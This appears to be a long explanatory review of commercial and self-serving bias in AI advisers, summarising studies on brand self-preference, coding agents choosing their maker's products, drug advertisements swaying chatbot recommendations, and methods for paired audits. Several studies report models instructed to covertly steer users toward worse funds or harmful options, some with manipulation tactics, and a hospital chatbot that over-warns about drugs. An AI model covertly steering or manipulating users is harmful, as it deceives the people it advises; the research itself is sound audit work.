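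All 11 models, from American, Chinese and French companies, leaned towards AI in both the salary and the degree estimates. This suggests a common source, such as years of enthusiastic writing about AI. The AI industry as a whole might benefit if more people invested in AI or studied it, but no company would gain an advantage over its rivals. It is even less clear who would profit from an inflated count of AI graduates. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that the lean could be stronger because of standing instructions that tell models they are AI assistants, and training that favours answers people find ambitious or agreeable, but they tested neither idea. The Claude models that gave lower odds of an AI crash when the user mentioned Anthropic are a better candidate for commercial bias, because their lean favoured one company in particular.

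### Brands that pay the chatbot's maker nothing

Models can strongly favour companies unconnected to their makers. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a choice of ten skincare products with identical prices, ratings and descriptions. One carried a well-known name such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

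The preference for CeraVe was weak, although it would have looked like overwhelming evidence of commercial bias if CeraVe had been a sponsor. An invented brand won half the time when its rating was 0.075 stars higher or its price was 7.3% lower. Recognising the name only broke ties, and choosing a brand that has survived in the market may be reasonable when nothing else distinguishes the products.

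The commission model also predicts that a sponsored product will win ties and near-ties. If an auditor found that a chatbot consistently favoured one company in close contests, the cause could therefore be either a commercial interest or simple familiarity. It is more informative to measure how large a disadvantage a product can overcome. Many of the models Wu and colleagues tested recommended a sponsored flight that cost far more than its rival, while a famous moisturiser lost to a rival with only a modest discount.

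The brand preference varied by model. With the smallest rating advantage Chu and Hou tested, the GPT model chose the invented brand 92% of the time, Gemini 83% and Claude 22%. Anthropic has no obvious commercial interest in moisturisers that its rivals lack, so even a large difference between companies' models is not evidence of a commercial motive unless it matches what each company stands to gain.

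Chatbots can also show national preferences. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) put more than 2,000 questions to GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on subjects such as hotel chains, electric cars and running shoes. The questions represented customers ranging from bargain hunters to people concerned about the environment. GPT and Gemini markedly favoured American brands and places across these groups. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was more balanced and did not show an equally strong preference for China. The prominence of American companies in training text is a simpler explanation than loyalty to the makers' home country, and it would also account for preferences that earn OpenAI and Google nothing.

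### Preference for one's own name

The clearest evidence that models favour their own makers comes from word association. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave chatbots a list of good and bad words and asked them to write one of two model names beside each. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 paired their own names with the good words and a rival's with the bad ones in between 87% and 98% of their answers, compared with the 50% expected of an impartial model. In further experiments, models also favoured their own companies and chief executives.

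GPT-4o's preference vanished when the researchers used the API, where it scored 51% against Claude and 53% against Gemini. ChatGPT's standing instructions on the website apparently identify the model, whereas the API version had no such information. Adding a line that identified it as ChatGPT restored the preference, with scores of 91% and 94%. When the researchers instead told it that it was Gemini, it gave almost all the good words to Gemini.

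This preference passes the test of differing between companies, but it follows the name in the instructions rather than the company that trained the model. It even appeared for a made-up model called Kingo. To check whether merely mentioning a name was enough, Lehr and colleagues told the models that they were not ChatGPT, and this did not produce the same preference for ChatGPT. Asking the models to be neutral did not remove the bias, which counts against the idea that they were only playing a role.

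In a real product, such a preference would usually serve the maker, because the standing instructions give the model the maker's brand name. But it would equally serve a competitor that licensed the same model and renamed it. So the companies' pursuit of revenue is unlikely to have taught the models this preference. A general association between "me" and "good", which is common in human writing, would produce the same results. The finding also means that an auditor who uses the API without naming the model could miss a bias that customers encounter.

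Pairing words with names is very different from giving advice, but Lehr and colleagues report that the preference also affected how models judged job candidates and proposals for AI technology. The donation experiment suggests that this preference might still fade in a conversation with someone who has views of their own.

A model's role may matter as well as its name. Wadi and Ma's *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026), cited in *Ads for Agents* (2026), calls one such effect "role-induced sponsorship bias". The *Loyalty Capture* experiments suggest a similar effect, since models cut more spending to protect a chief executive's bonus when they reported to that executive than when they reported to an auditor. The operator writes the role into the prompt, like the name, but does not ask for the favouritism, so a bias that depends on the role falls between prompted and learned evidence.

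### Coding agents that choose their maker's products

A coding agent's choices could bring its maker revenue directly. When a developer asks an agent to build an app that uses AI, the agent chooses which company's model the app will call, and that company can charge for every request. *The Quiet Bundling* reports that when the choice was left open, Claude used Anthropic's software kit more than 80% of the time and OpenAI's Codex used OpenAI's essentially every time. In another test, agents that designed a system for evaluating answers tended to make their own model the most authoritative judge.

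Here each model favours its own maker, in line with the maker's financial interest. Familiarity could also plausibly explain this, because a company may well train its coding agent on examples that use its own products. Codex's behaviour fits that explanation, since it mostly switched when it learned that the rival's product was better, much as the skincare recommendations changed once an unknown brand had a better rating. Claude, however, kept choosing Anthropic's product at about the same rate even when told that GPT would be the better choice.

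Claude's persistence is harder to attribute to a tie-break, but it does not show that Anthropic's revenue influenced the training. Claude might have discounted the claim as unreliable, or have been much better at writing code for the familiar interface. Giving it equally detailed documentation for both products would help rule out the second possibility, and telling it that it was Codex would show whether this preference, too, depends on the name.

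## Financial and health advice

Finance and medicine both have well-documented cases of self-serving bias in advice, including two in deployed software. Many people now consult AI on these subjects. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) cites a survey of 836 British retail investors in which 54% had used AI to find investment information. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of about 230 million people discussing their health with ChatGPT each week.

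Much financial and health advice is a credence good, meaning that users cannot judge its quality even after following it. In both cases involving deployed software, people at the company deliberately designed the bias, and in most of the chatbot experiments, researchers wrote it into the prompt. The best candidate for a learned bias is a hospital chatbot in China.

### Trained visitors and financial advisers

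Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) tested human advisers in *The Market for Financial Advice*. They trained people to pose as ordinary clients and sent them on 284 visits to advisers in the Boston area. Each visitor described an assigned portfolio: investments bought because they had just gone up, a large holding of their employer's stock, diversified index funds with low fees, or only cash.

Assigning the portfolios made it possible to separate the client's interest from the adviser's. A client with too much company stock should sell some of it, and an adviser can earn fees by reinvesting the money, so good advice is also profitable. A client with low-fee index funds should mostly keep them, which earns the adviser very little.

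The advisers often encouraged visitors to keep chasing returns, and they tended to push actively managed funds with higher fees even when the visitor already had a diversified, low-fee portfolio. They recommended active funds in about half of the visits and index funds in about 7.5%.

Nobody had told these advisers to favour expensive funds for the experiment. The researchers discovered the bias because they had chosen the portfolios, which gave them a benchmark for each client. They could not observe whether the advisers believed in their own recommendations, but evidence from Canadian advisers' personal portfolios suggests that many advisers do.

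A language model with no stake in the answer seems to give more conventional advice. *AI Financial Advice*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, asked a representative sample of people to write requests for advice on spending and investing, and gave these to GPT-5.2. Following the answers would lead more people to hold diversified stock funds, reduce the proportion of their investments in stocks as they aged, and keep larger savings buffers. Economists generally recommend all three.

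This gives investigators a baseline for measuring a tilt in the same model, but the baseline is complicated because GPT-5.2 recommended different equity shares to men and women. Two-thirds of the difference arose because men and women wrote different prompts, and the rest came from gender labels. An auditor comparing a bank's chatbot with a model that has no commercial stake would have to send both the same requests, or might mistake a difference between customers for a commercial bias.

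### Schwab's automated portfolios

Replacing a salesperson with software does not remove a conflict of interest. In March 2015, the American broker Charles Schwab launched Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a "robo-adviser" that selects and manages investments automatically. Schwab advertised that the service had no advisory or hidden fees. Every portfolio held between 6% and about 30% of the client's money in cash. Schwab moved this cash to its own bank, which lent it at a higher interest rate than it paid the clients.

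In an order of June 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Schwab had set the amount of cash clients held according to how much revenue it wanted from the service, while telling them that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount. Schwab's own data showed that, under most market conditions, the cash would leave clients with lower returns for the same risk. The SEC objected to what Schwab had told clients between March 2015 and November 2018. Three Schwab companies paid $187 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. About $52 million of this was repayment of gains with interest, a rough indication of how much the SEC thought the firm had earned improperly.

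A firm can make as much from a client's cash as it would from an advisory fee. Suppose a client has a $50,000 portfolio with 10% in cash, and the firm's bank earns 2.5 percentage points more on the cash than it pays the client. The bank makes $125 a year, the same as an advisory fee of 0.25%. If the client could expect to earn five points more by investing the $5,000, holding it in cash costs them $250 a year in expected returns. That is twice what the fee would have cost, although part of the $250 reflects the lower return expected from a safer asset.

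Schwab's bias was a design decision, which the software then applied to every client. Examining the software's calculations might not have revealed anything wrong, because Schwab had supplied the amount of cash as an input. Clients could see the cash in their accounts, and competitors criticised it as soon as the service launched, but clients could not see that the cash share came from a revenue target. The SEC established this by examining how Schwab had made the decision, which customers and competitors had no power to do.

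Many banks' assistants also follow fixed rules. Bank of America says its assistant, Erica, has served nearly 50 million users since 2018. Erica gives predefined responses and does not use a language model, according to Greubel and colleagues. If such an assistant favoured the bank's products, someone would probably have written the favourable responses.

### Choosing between two index funds

Greubel and colleagues ran an online experiment in April and May 2026 to find out how strongly a chatbot can affect an investment decision in which it has a stake. Of the 3,700 participants in the final sample, 2,300 acted as investors and the rest played advisers or a bank.

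Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and decided how much, x, to put into an index fund every time. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value, and Fund B took 6 units and 3%. Since the index multiplies both investments by the same amount, the comparison depends only on the fees. Fund A is better when

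0.91(x − 2) > 0.97(x − 6),

which is true when x is below 66.7. Anyone who invested 66 units or less should therefore choose A, and everyone else should choose B. This holds whatever the index does and however the investor feels about risk, so the experiment has an unusually clean user-benefit benchmark.

The researchers randomly instructed GPT-5 mini to promote one of the funds, without telling it which arguments to use. Some investors heard only that an AI adviser could help them. Others heard that their bank provided the chatbot and that another participant, representing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which fund they chose. A third group talked to human advisers and knew that each adviser would earn £2.50 if the investor chose the fund the adviser had been assigned to promote.

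Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows how this changed with each kind of adviser.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no stake mentioned | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank, bonus disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
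| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbot improved investors' choices when it promoted the better fund and worsened them by slightly more when it promoted the worse one. Across all 1,200 investors who used it, about 63% made the right choice, almost exactly the same as without advice. An auditor who measured only the average accuracy of investors' choices could conclude that the chatbot had no effect, even though it had reversed many of them, some for the better and some for the worse.

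Disclosing the bonus did not reduce the chatbot's influence, but the disclosure left out which fund would trigger the payment. Investors therefore could not correct for the bias. They could only have trusted the advice less overall, and they did not. A clearer disclosure might have worked better, although labelling the promoted books also had little effect in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop study.

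The chatbot was clearly more persuasive than ordinary participants, whether promoting the better fund or the worse one. Its advantage over professional advisers is less certain, because only 200 investors talked to a professional. When the advisers promoted the worse fund, the difference between the professionals and the chatbot was not statistically significant.

Knowing more about investing gave limited protection against a chatbot that promoted the worse fund. People who invested at least 67 units tended to have higher financial literacy, and 87.7% of them chose the better fund without advice. Only about 48% did when the chatbot promoted the worse one. The 87.7% may overstate their skill, since anyone who just picked the lower management fee would have chosen fund B, which was the better fund for this group. For people who invested less, picking the lower fee led to the worse fund, and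 only 28.1% chose correctly without advice. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised that share to 74% or more.

Greubel and colleagues analysed the conversations to explain the chatbot's advantage. Most investors sent only one message, whether to a person or the chatbot, so the advantage did not come from longer conversations. The chatbot discussed fees in 91% of conversations, compared with 81% for the human advisers, but this did not explain its advantage either. A general score for persuasiveness accounted for more of it. However, GPT-5 mini assigned these scores and might have favoured arguments in its own style, even though the researchers did not tell it which adviser was an AI.

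The researchers instructed the chatbot to be biased, and they could measure the bias because they knew which fund was better. In a separate check, GPT-5 mini identified the better fund 99% of the time when asked to. Its bad recommendations therefore did not come from an inability to do the calculation, though it may not have worked out the right answer each time before promoting the wrong one.

The investors also had little reason to be careful. Under the experiment's rules, choosing the worse fund cost them less than 9 pence on average, however much they invested. With a real pension at stake, more people might check the fees or ask someone else. But real products can have more than two fees, and a customer who chooses wrongly may never receive a clear correction.

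### Unnecessary fillings in Zurich

Researchers also study medical advice by sending trained visitors to experts. For *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Zurich. Twenty-eight per cent recommended treatment anyway, and their recommendations differed widely.

This rate alone does not measure self-serving bias. A patient with healthy teeth cannot be undertreated, so even an honest dentist who often misread X-rays would err only in the profitable direction. An audit that also included patients who needed a filling could show whether dentists missed real problems as often as they diagnosed nonexistent ones.

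Dentists who could offer an earlier appointment were more likely to recommend unnecessary treatment. This makes a financial explanation more plausible, since they may have had empty slots to fill. Having more dentists nearby made no significant difference. In standard visits, the patient received fewer unnecessary recommendations when presented as having a higher social status. The bias came from the dentists' own judgment or incentives, not from the experiment's design or instructions, and the researchers discovered it by controlling what the patient needed.

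An AI adviser could improve on this human benchmark without being impartial, as long as it was less biased than the local dentist. But a dentist who recommends too many fillings affects only their own patients, whereas a chatbot can repeat the same error with everyone who describes the same symptoms.

### Paid-for prompts in doctors' software

Practice Fusion sold American doctors software for keeping patients' records. The software also displayed "clinical decision support" alerts, which are meant to remind doctors of relevant tests and treatments during a patient's visit. In January 2020, the US Justice Department announced that the company would pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations into payments it had taken from drug companies in connection with these alerts.

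Practice Fusion admitted asking for and receiving nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer for an alert about pain. The manufacturer paid from its marketing budget, and its staff helped design the alert. Reuters identified the manufacturer as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. According to Bloomberg News, the alert prompted doctors to ask about pain and then listed treatment options that included opioids. Practice Fusion had pitched the arrangement to the manufacturer as a way to increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids.

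The alert ran from 2016 to 2019 and appeared more than 230 million times. At $1 million, that is less than half a cent per appearance. The civil settlement also covered allegations about thirteen similar arrangements with drug companies.

This bias was deliberate, and it was covert because doctors had reason to think the alert reflected medical guidance. Each alert could also look reasonable, since asking a patient about pain is normal care. A federal investigation uncovered the arrangement and gave prosecutors access to evidence about why the alert existed, which doctors using the software had not seen.

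The case is unusually clear because a payment and a plan connected the manufacturer's interests to the software's advice. A medical chatbot trained on sales or repeat visits might give similar advice without any such payment or plan, and an investigator who searched the company's emails for a deal would find nothing. The alert also influenced doctors, who know much more than most patients, so having an expert between the software and the patient is not a complete safeguard.

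### Drug advertisements shown to chatbots

A chatbot's treatment recommendations can change when its prompt includes an advertisement. Omar and colleagues tested this in a November 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 cases written by doctors, each with a choice of four drugs. In some trials, a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement came immediately before the case. Everything else stayed the same.

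Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that AI chatbots chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. In four combinations of model and case, the rate rose from zero to 100%. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a heart failure drug, according to Jeannot (2026) in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*.

The increase varied widely between companies. It was more than 20 percentage points for each of the three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's three most advanced models in the test showed no clear effect. The researchers used versions from February 2026, so newer models may behave differently.

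The influence was hard to see in the answers. In a subset of free-text responses, only 29.9% mentioned the advertisement, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models' stated confidence did not change. Yet responses that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% for other responses.

The advertisements mostly shifted the models' recommendations among medically acceptable drugs, much as commissions sway advisers choosing between similarly good options. They did not clearly increase recommendations for unproven supplements or plainly inferior drugs. A doctor reviewing one answer at a time would find little to correct, although the drugs might differ in price or side effects.

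This behaviour was prompted, but less directly than in most sponsorship experiments, because the advertisement described the drug without asking the model to recommend it. As in the flight experiment, the models' readiness to act on the advertisement presumably came from their training. The researchers found the effect by comparing responses to the same cases with and without the advertisement.

It is less clear that the bias was self-serving. A human adviser on commission earns money from a recommendation, but these models had no information that choosing the drug would earn their makers money. They may have treated the advertisement as additional evidence, in which case an independent leaflet with the same claims could have had a similar effect. Adding such a leaflet to the experiment would help separate the influence of advertising from that of information.

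For this to happen in a deployed product, the advertisement must also be part of the model's input, because one displayed beside a finished answer cannot influence that answer. If the operator puts the advertisement in the input and earns more when users buy the drug, it would benefit from the model's susceptibility without instructing the model to favour anything. Omar and colleagues tested one advertisement and one question at a time, and did not examine whether the answers changed what doctors prescribed or patients bought.

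Models can prefer particular drugs even without an advertisement. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Health* in which five leading models overwhelmingly favoured certain well-known products over others with the same active ingredient. A simulation suggested that following their advice would substantially increase spending on medicines. Drug manufacturers would gain from this preference, but there is no sign that the models' makers would. Familiarity is enough to explain the preference, as it is for the famous skincare brands.

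### A hospital chatbot that preferred tests to drugs

Chen and colleagues studied a chatbot that patients used before seeing a doctor. It ran on a general-purpose language model that a start-up had adapted for healthcare. In June 2025, a large public hospital in Sichuan began randomly offering it to half of the adult patients who booked online with 117 of its doctors. The month-long experiment covered 11,666 completed visits.

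The chatbot discussed drugs much more warily than diagnostic tests. It included a warning 87.6% of the time when discussing antibiotics and recommended them without reservation only 7.8% of the time. For traditional Chinese medicine, the figures were 90.8% and 3.8%. It recommended diagnostic tests without reservation in 94.5% of the cases where it discussed them. It usually raised the subject itself, since tests came up in 58% of its replies but only 8.5% of patients' messages.

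Patients' treatment shifted in the same direction. Offering the chatbot reduced the share of visits with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. When patients had access to the chatbot, they used it before only 17% of visits. If the offer had no effect on those who ignored it, using the chatbot reduced prescriptions by about 27 points and increased testing by about 16. The effects were concentrated among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' views.

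Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's pattern to AI companies' fear of lawsuits. A company could face legal trouble if its model recommended a drug that harmed someone, but patients and the health system pay for unnecessary tests. OpenAI's published guidelines at the time listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as an objective, and told models to give medical information without definitive advice. Anthropic has also said it designed Claude to include disclaimers and direct users to health professionals.

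If this explanation is right, the chatbot is closer to the central concern about unintended bias than Schwab or Practice Fusion is. Developers asked for caution about treatment, but the published rules did not include an instruction to recommend more tests. The chatbot's tendency to recommend tests could have developed because training discouraged recommending treatment but did not restrict recommending tests. The developer would have a stake in this bias because it would lower the risk of being sued, even though it would bring in no revenue.

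But the liability explanation is an inference. Nobody compared the chatbot with a version whose developer faced no liability, so it is unknown whether liability tilted its advice, or by how much. The model could have learned to warn about drugs and suggest tests from medical websites, which do both. Testing a patient before recommending an antibiotic is also often good medicine. The start-up's own adaptations are another possible cause.

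The hospital's interests do not explain the pattern well. Chinese hospitals sell most of their drugs directly to patients, and drugs made up roughly 70% of outpatient spending in public hospitals between 2014 and 2019. A chatbot designed to raise the hospital's revenue would be unlikely to warn patients about drugs so often. Spending on drugs fell and spending on tests rose modestly, leaving the total unchanged.

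It is also unclear whether the patients were worse off. Chinese doctors are known to overprescribe antibiotics, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary. Patients offered the chatbot were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, though this result was only marginally significant and might mean they had gone elsewhere. They also reported less satisfaction with the visit and less willingness to follow the doctor's advice. Chen and colleagues do not claim to know whether the overall effect was good or bad.

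The researchers found the pattern by classifying the chatbot's replies and comparing randomly chosen patients. The effect on doctors disappeared when the experiment ended. Among the patients, the reduction in prescriptions faded over the following months, but those who had been offered the chatbot remained 1.6 percentage points more likely to have a test.

### Harmful advice that people called helpful

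Many companies judge their assistants by asking users whether the answer helped. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how people rate an adviser that secretly works against them. *PNAS* published the final version in September 2026.

In the experiment, 233 participants each faced three hypothetical decisions. Some were about purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, and others were about emotional problems, such as a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three bad ones. For purchases, the bad options were a product that did not exist, one that was more than the person needed, and one that would commit them to a subscription. For emotional problems, they were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

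Participants rated the options, talked to one of three AI advisers for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The first adviser tried to help them. The second secretly aimed to steer them towards a particular bad option, and the third had the same aim plus manipulation tactics from psychology. The advisers received a profile of the participant's personality.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), which summarises the published version of the paper, reports that the two manipulative advisers multiplied the odds of people preferring a bad option by roughly five to eight. The largest shifts were 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems. An earlier version of the paper gave two different figures, 28.3% and 35.8%, for how often people moved to a bad option after consulting the helpful adviser about a purchase. Because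 some people chose badly even with the helpful adviser, the effect of the hidden aim is the difference between the manipulative advisers' results and the helpful adviser's.

Adding the manipulation tactics did not reliably increase the effect, but it may have made the adviser's hidden aim easier to notice. For purchases, 28.9% of participants whose adviser used the tactics mentioned an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those whose adviser had only the hidden aim and none of those with the helpful adviser. For emotional problems, the figures were 9.7%, 8.1% and 2.5% respectively.

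Most people still described the manipulative advisers as helpful:

| Adviser | Called helpful, purchases | Called helpful, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to help | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Hidden aim | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% |

A high rating is therefore poor evidence that advice is good, although the ratings did carry some information. In the purchase scenarios, the adviser with tactics scored almost 19 points below the helpful one, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance even with only about 40 people in each group. A company comparing the two in an A/B test on satisfaction might well have picked the helpful one. For emotional problems, the adviser with only a hidden aim was rated almost the same as the helpful one, so a satisfaction test would have given the company no reason to reject it.

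Sabour and colleagues instructed the advisers to be biased, and gave them a stronger incentive to harm users than a sales commission would. The prompt gave the advisers 100 points if the user chose the hidden target, 50 for any other bad option and nothing for the good one. A seller on commission earns the same whether or not the product suits the buyer, and gains nothing when the buyer picks some other bad product. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to an adviser that is trying to harm them. The researchers could measure the harm because they had decided in advance which option was best. However, the scenarios were hypothetical, and people might have been more careful with their own money or friendships.

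## Tests that change only what the adviser stands to gain

Regulators exposed Schwab's cash allocations and Practice Fusion's opioid alerts by examining how the companies had made their decisions. Outside auditors can rarely see how such decisions are made, and they can't rely on complaints, because users seldom notice when a chatbot steers them. Auditors can still run a paired test if they can change what the adviser stands to gain.

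### How to run a paired test

Suppose a travel company's chatbot recommends one of two hotels, and an auditor wants to know whether commissions affect its choice. The test has five steps:

1. Fix the user and the options. Each request describes a traveller's budget, dates and preferences and both hotels' prices and features, and these stay the same in both versions.
2. Vary the stake. In one version, the chatbot's instructions state that the operator earns a commission on one of the hotels. In the other, they state that it earns the same from both. Leaving money out of the second version altogether would be a mistake, because a mention of money might change the answer whoever gains.
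3. Randomise which hotel pays the commission, and which one the chatbot reads about first.
4. Score the answers against a user-benefit benchmark, chosen before the test, of which hotel suits each traveller better.
5. Compare the two answers for each traveller.

If an auditor doesn't randomise which hotel pays the commission, a chatbot that recommends a hotel because it is good could look biased by the commission. Suppose the chatbot recommends hotel A to 70% of travellers when A pays the commission and to 60% when B pays it. An auditor who always put the commission on A would see only the 70%, and might attribute all 20 points above an even split to the commission. Moving the commission from B to A actually adds only ten points to A's share. If the commission works equally well for both hotels, each gains five points compared with no commission.

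The order of the answers can matter even more. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), three commercial models judged which of two answers was better, and each changed more than 45% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places.

The benchmark separates the harm the commission does from the number of answers it changes. If the commission moves 50 travellers from the better hotel to the worse one and 20 the other way, it changes 70 answers but leaves only 30 more people with the worse hotel.

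### How many answers it takes

Small tilts are expensive to detect. Suppose the auditor gives each version of the request to a separate group of travellers, and the commission raises the share of answers recommending the paying hotel from 50% to 52%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and d is the difference between them. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the significance level with the 80% chance of success. With p₁ = 0.50, p₂ = 0.52 and d = 0.02, n comes to about 9,800, or 19,600 answers in total. Detecting a one-point shift would take four times as many. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for this kind of calculation, cites earlier work showing that standard language test sets are too small to detect many of the effects that papers report.

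Most of those answers go towards averaging out differences between travellers. One hotel will be the obvious choice for some people whatever the commission, and by chance one group may contain more of them. In a paired test, each traveller appears in both versions, so these differences cancel. Only the pairs in which the two answers disagree carry any information about the commission. If s is the share of pairs that disagree, the number of pairs needed is approximately

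n = 7.85 × s / d².

For the same two-point shift:

| Pairs that disagree | Pairs needed | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 390 | 780 |
| 10% | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 7,840 |
| 50% | 9,810 | 19,620 |

The top and bottom rows are the limits on the rate of disagreement that *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives for paired medical tests. At 2%, every disagreement is due to the commission and favours the paying hotel. At 50%, the two answers to one traveller are no more alike than answers to two different travellers, so pairing does not reduce the sample size needed.

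A chatbot's position between these limits depends on how consistent it is, which the auditor can measure by sending the same version twice. If the two answers differ 20% of the time, the test will need nearly 4,000 pairs. Asking each version several times and comparing the averages reduces this noise. The tilted budgeting assistant would be much easier to detect, because its bias changes one answer in eight, always towards "keep". If it otherwise answered consistently, about 60 pairs would be enough, compared with about 240 users in each of two separate groups.

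Twenty paraphrases of each of 100 travellers' requests contain much less information than 2,000 unrelated requests, because paraphrases tend to get similar answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors that account for both pairing and this kind of clustering. The problem is common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the true error is twice the reported one, the auditor needs four times as much data to reach the reported precision.

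### TourMart: a commission in the prompt

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) applied a paired design to simulated travel agents. Travel sites already run A/B tests on how many people book, but Liu points out that bookings rise whether a chatbot finds travellers a better match or talks them into a worse one.

Each simulated market had three to five hotels, two or three airlines and three to six travellers. One language model, Qwen2.5-7B, played the travel agent, with instructions to maximise the platform's commission. It recommended a package to each traveller in a short message. Liu then paired this message with a template that gave only the same package's price, commission rate and any extras.

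Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, read both versions as the traveller. It rated how well the package seemed to fit, how far it trusted the message, how risky the purchase felt and how urgent. A fixed formula turned these ratings into a decision. The traveller accepts if

value − price + m × budget ≥ t × budget,

where t is the traveller's threshold and m is the effect of the message:

m = 0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency.

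The formula keeps m between −0.05 and 0.05 and excludes any package whose cost exceeds its value by more than 10% of the budget.

A traveller with a budget of $2,000 and a threshold of 5% wants a package worth at least $100 more than it costs. The package on offer is worth $80 more. If the template produces a fit rating of 0.2 and the other ratings are zero, the message adds $12 to that margin and the traveller declines. If the sales message raises the fit rating to 0.5, it adds $30 and the traveller accepts.

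Across the 143 pairs, travellers accepted the package 81 times with the sales message (56.64%) and 70 times with the template (48.95%), a difference of 7.69 percentage points. The decision was the same in 130 pairs. In 12 of the other 13, the traveller accepted only with the sales message, and in one only with the template.

McNemar's test ignores the 130 pairs that agree. If the sales message made no difference, each of the 13 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 1, in either direction, is

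p = 2 × (1 + 13) / 2¹³ = 0.003.

The result was weaker when Llama-3.1-8B played the traveller. All five disagreements favoured the sales message, a difference of 3.5 points, but five disagreements cannot give a p-value below 0.0625. Liu had chosen the exact McNemar test in advance and reported the result as not significant. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* shows that the exact test has considerably less power than some alternatives. One of these, the "mid-p" version, would give 0.031 here, but switching to it after seeing the data would defeat the purpose of choosing a test in advance. Liu instead ran a larger follow-up with 270 pairs, in which all eight disagreements favoured the sales message (2.96 points, p = 0.008).

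### What the 7.69 points measure

Liu suggests that a company could report "7.7 extra commission-steered recommendations per 100 paired traveler sessions". That would be misleading even for this simulation, because the figure counts accepted packages, not recommended ones. The package was also the same in both versions, so an agent that steered people mainly by choosing expensive packages could score zero.

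Liu also kept only cases where the traveller was close enough to the threshold that a message could plausibly change the decision. This is an efficient way to find an effect, but it inflates the average effect. If a fifth of all travellers were that close and nobody else changed their mind, the overall effect would be about 1.5 points.

No people took part, and the size of the effect depends on a formula that Liu wrote. When Liu tripled the weight of the message and doubled the cap on its effect, the difference rose to 10.49 points. The simulation sometimes produced several versions of the same traveller and package, and the main analysis kept only the last. Matching every version separately gives 409 pairs and also changes the effect size.

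The comparison changes more than the adviser's stake. The sales message is prose from a model pursuing commission, while the template is a bare list that discloses the commission rate. Some of the 7.69 points could therefore arise because prose persuades better than a list, or because the disclosure puts travellers off. A cleaner comparison would use the same model with instructions to maximise the traveller's welfare. Liu's simulation included such instructions, but the paired analysis did not use them.

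The template was not neutral for every reader either, since the Llama traveller gave it an average fit rating of 0.60 and the Qwen traveller gave it an average of 0.01. Liu's word filter also classified 55.9% of the sales agent's messages as refusals or hedges, so a better sales agent might have had a larger effect.

TourMart is prompted evidence, so its method could help a company check what its own sales instructions do, but not find a learned bias.

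### A lean towards whatever the user already has

A chatbot can discourage people from cancelling even if it has no interest in the operator's revenue. Researchers at the University of Waterloo tested 11 language models on more than 7,500 questions about cars, recipes, home heating and climate policy, sending nearly 55,000 prompts in all. When asked whether to proceed with a plan, the models said "yes" 70% of the time if it was already in place and 34% if it was new, according to the university's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026).

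AI companies have no obvious stake in whether a government keeps its existing climate policies. But if the budgeting assistant had the same lean towards keeping what already exists, it would tell too many users to keep their subscriptions. An auditor who compared its advice with the benchmark would see errors that favoured the operator, just as if the $20 had biased the advice.

To separate the two explanations, the auditor can ask the same question about a similar subscription from an unrelated company. The price, features and benefit to the user should stay the same, and the two companies should be about equally well known. The auditor can also ask about starting a subscription, where a preference for the status quo and a preference for revenue pull in opposite directions:

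| Question | Effect of a status-quo lean | Effect of a revenue lean |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the operator's product? | More "yes" | More "yes" |
| Keep the unrelated company's product? | More "yes" | None |
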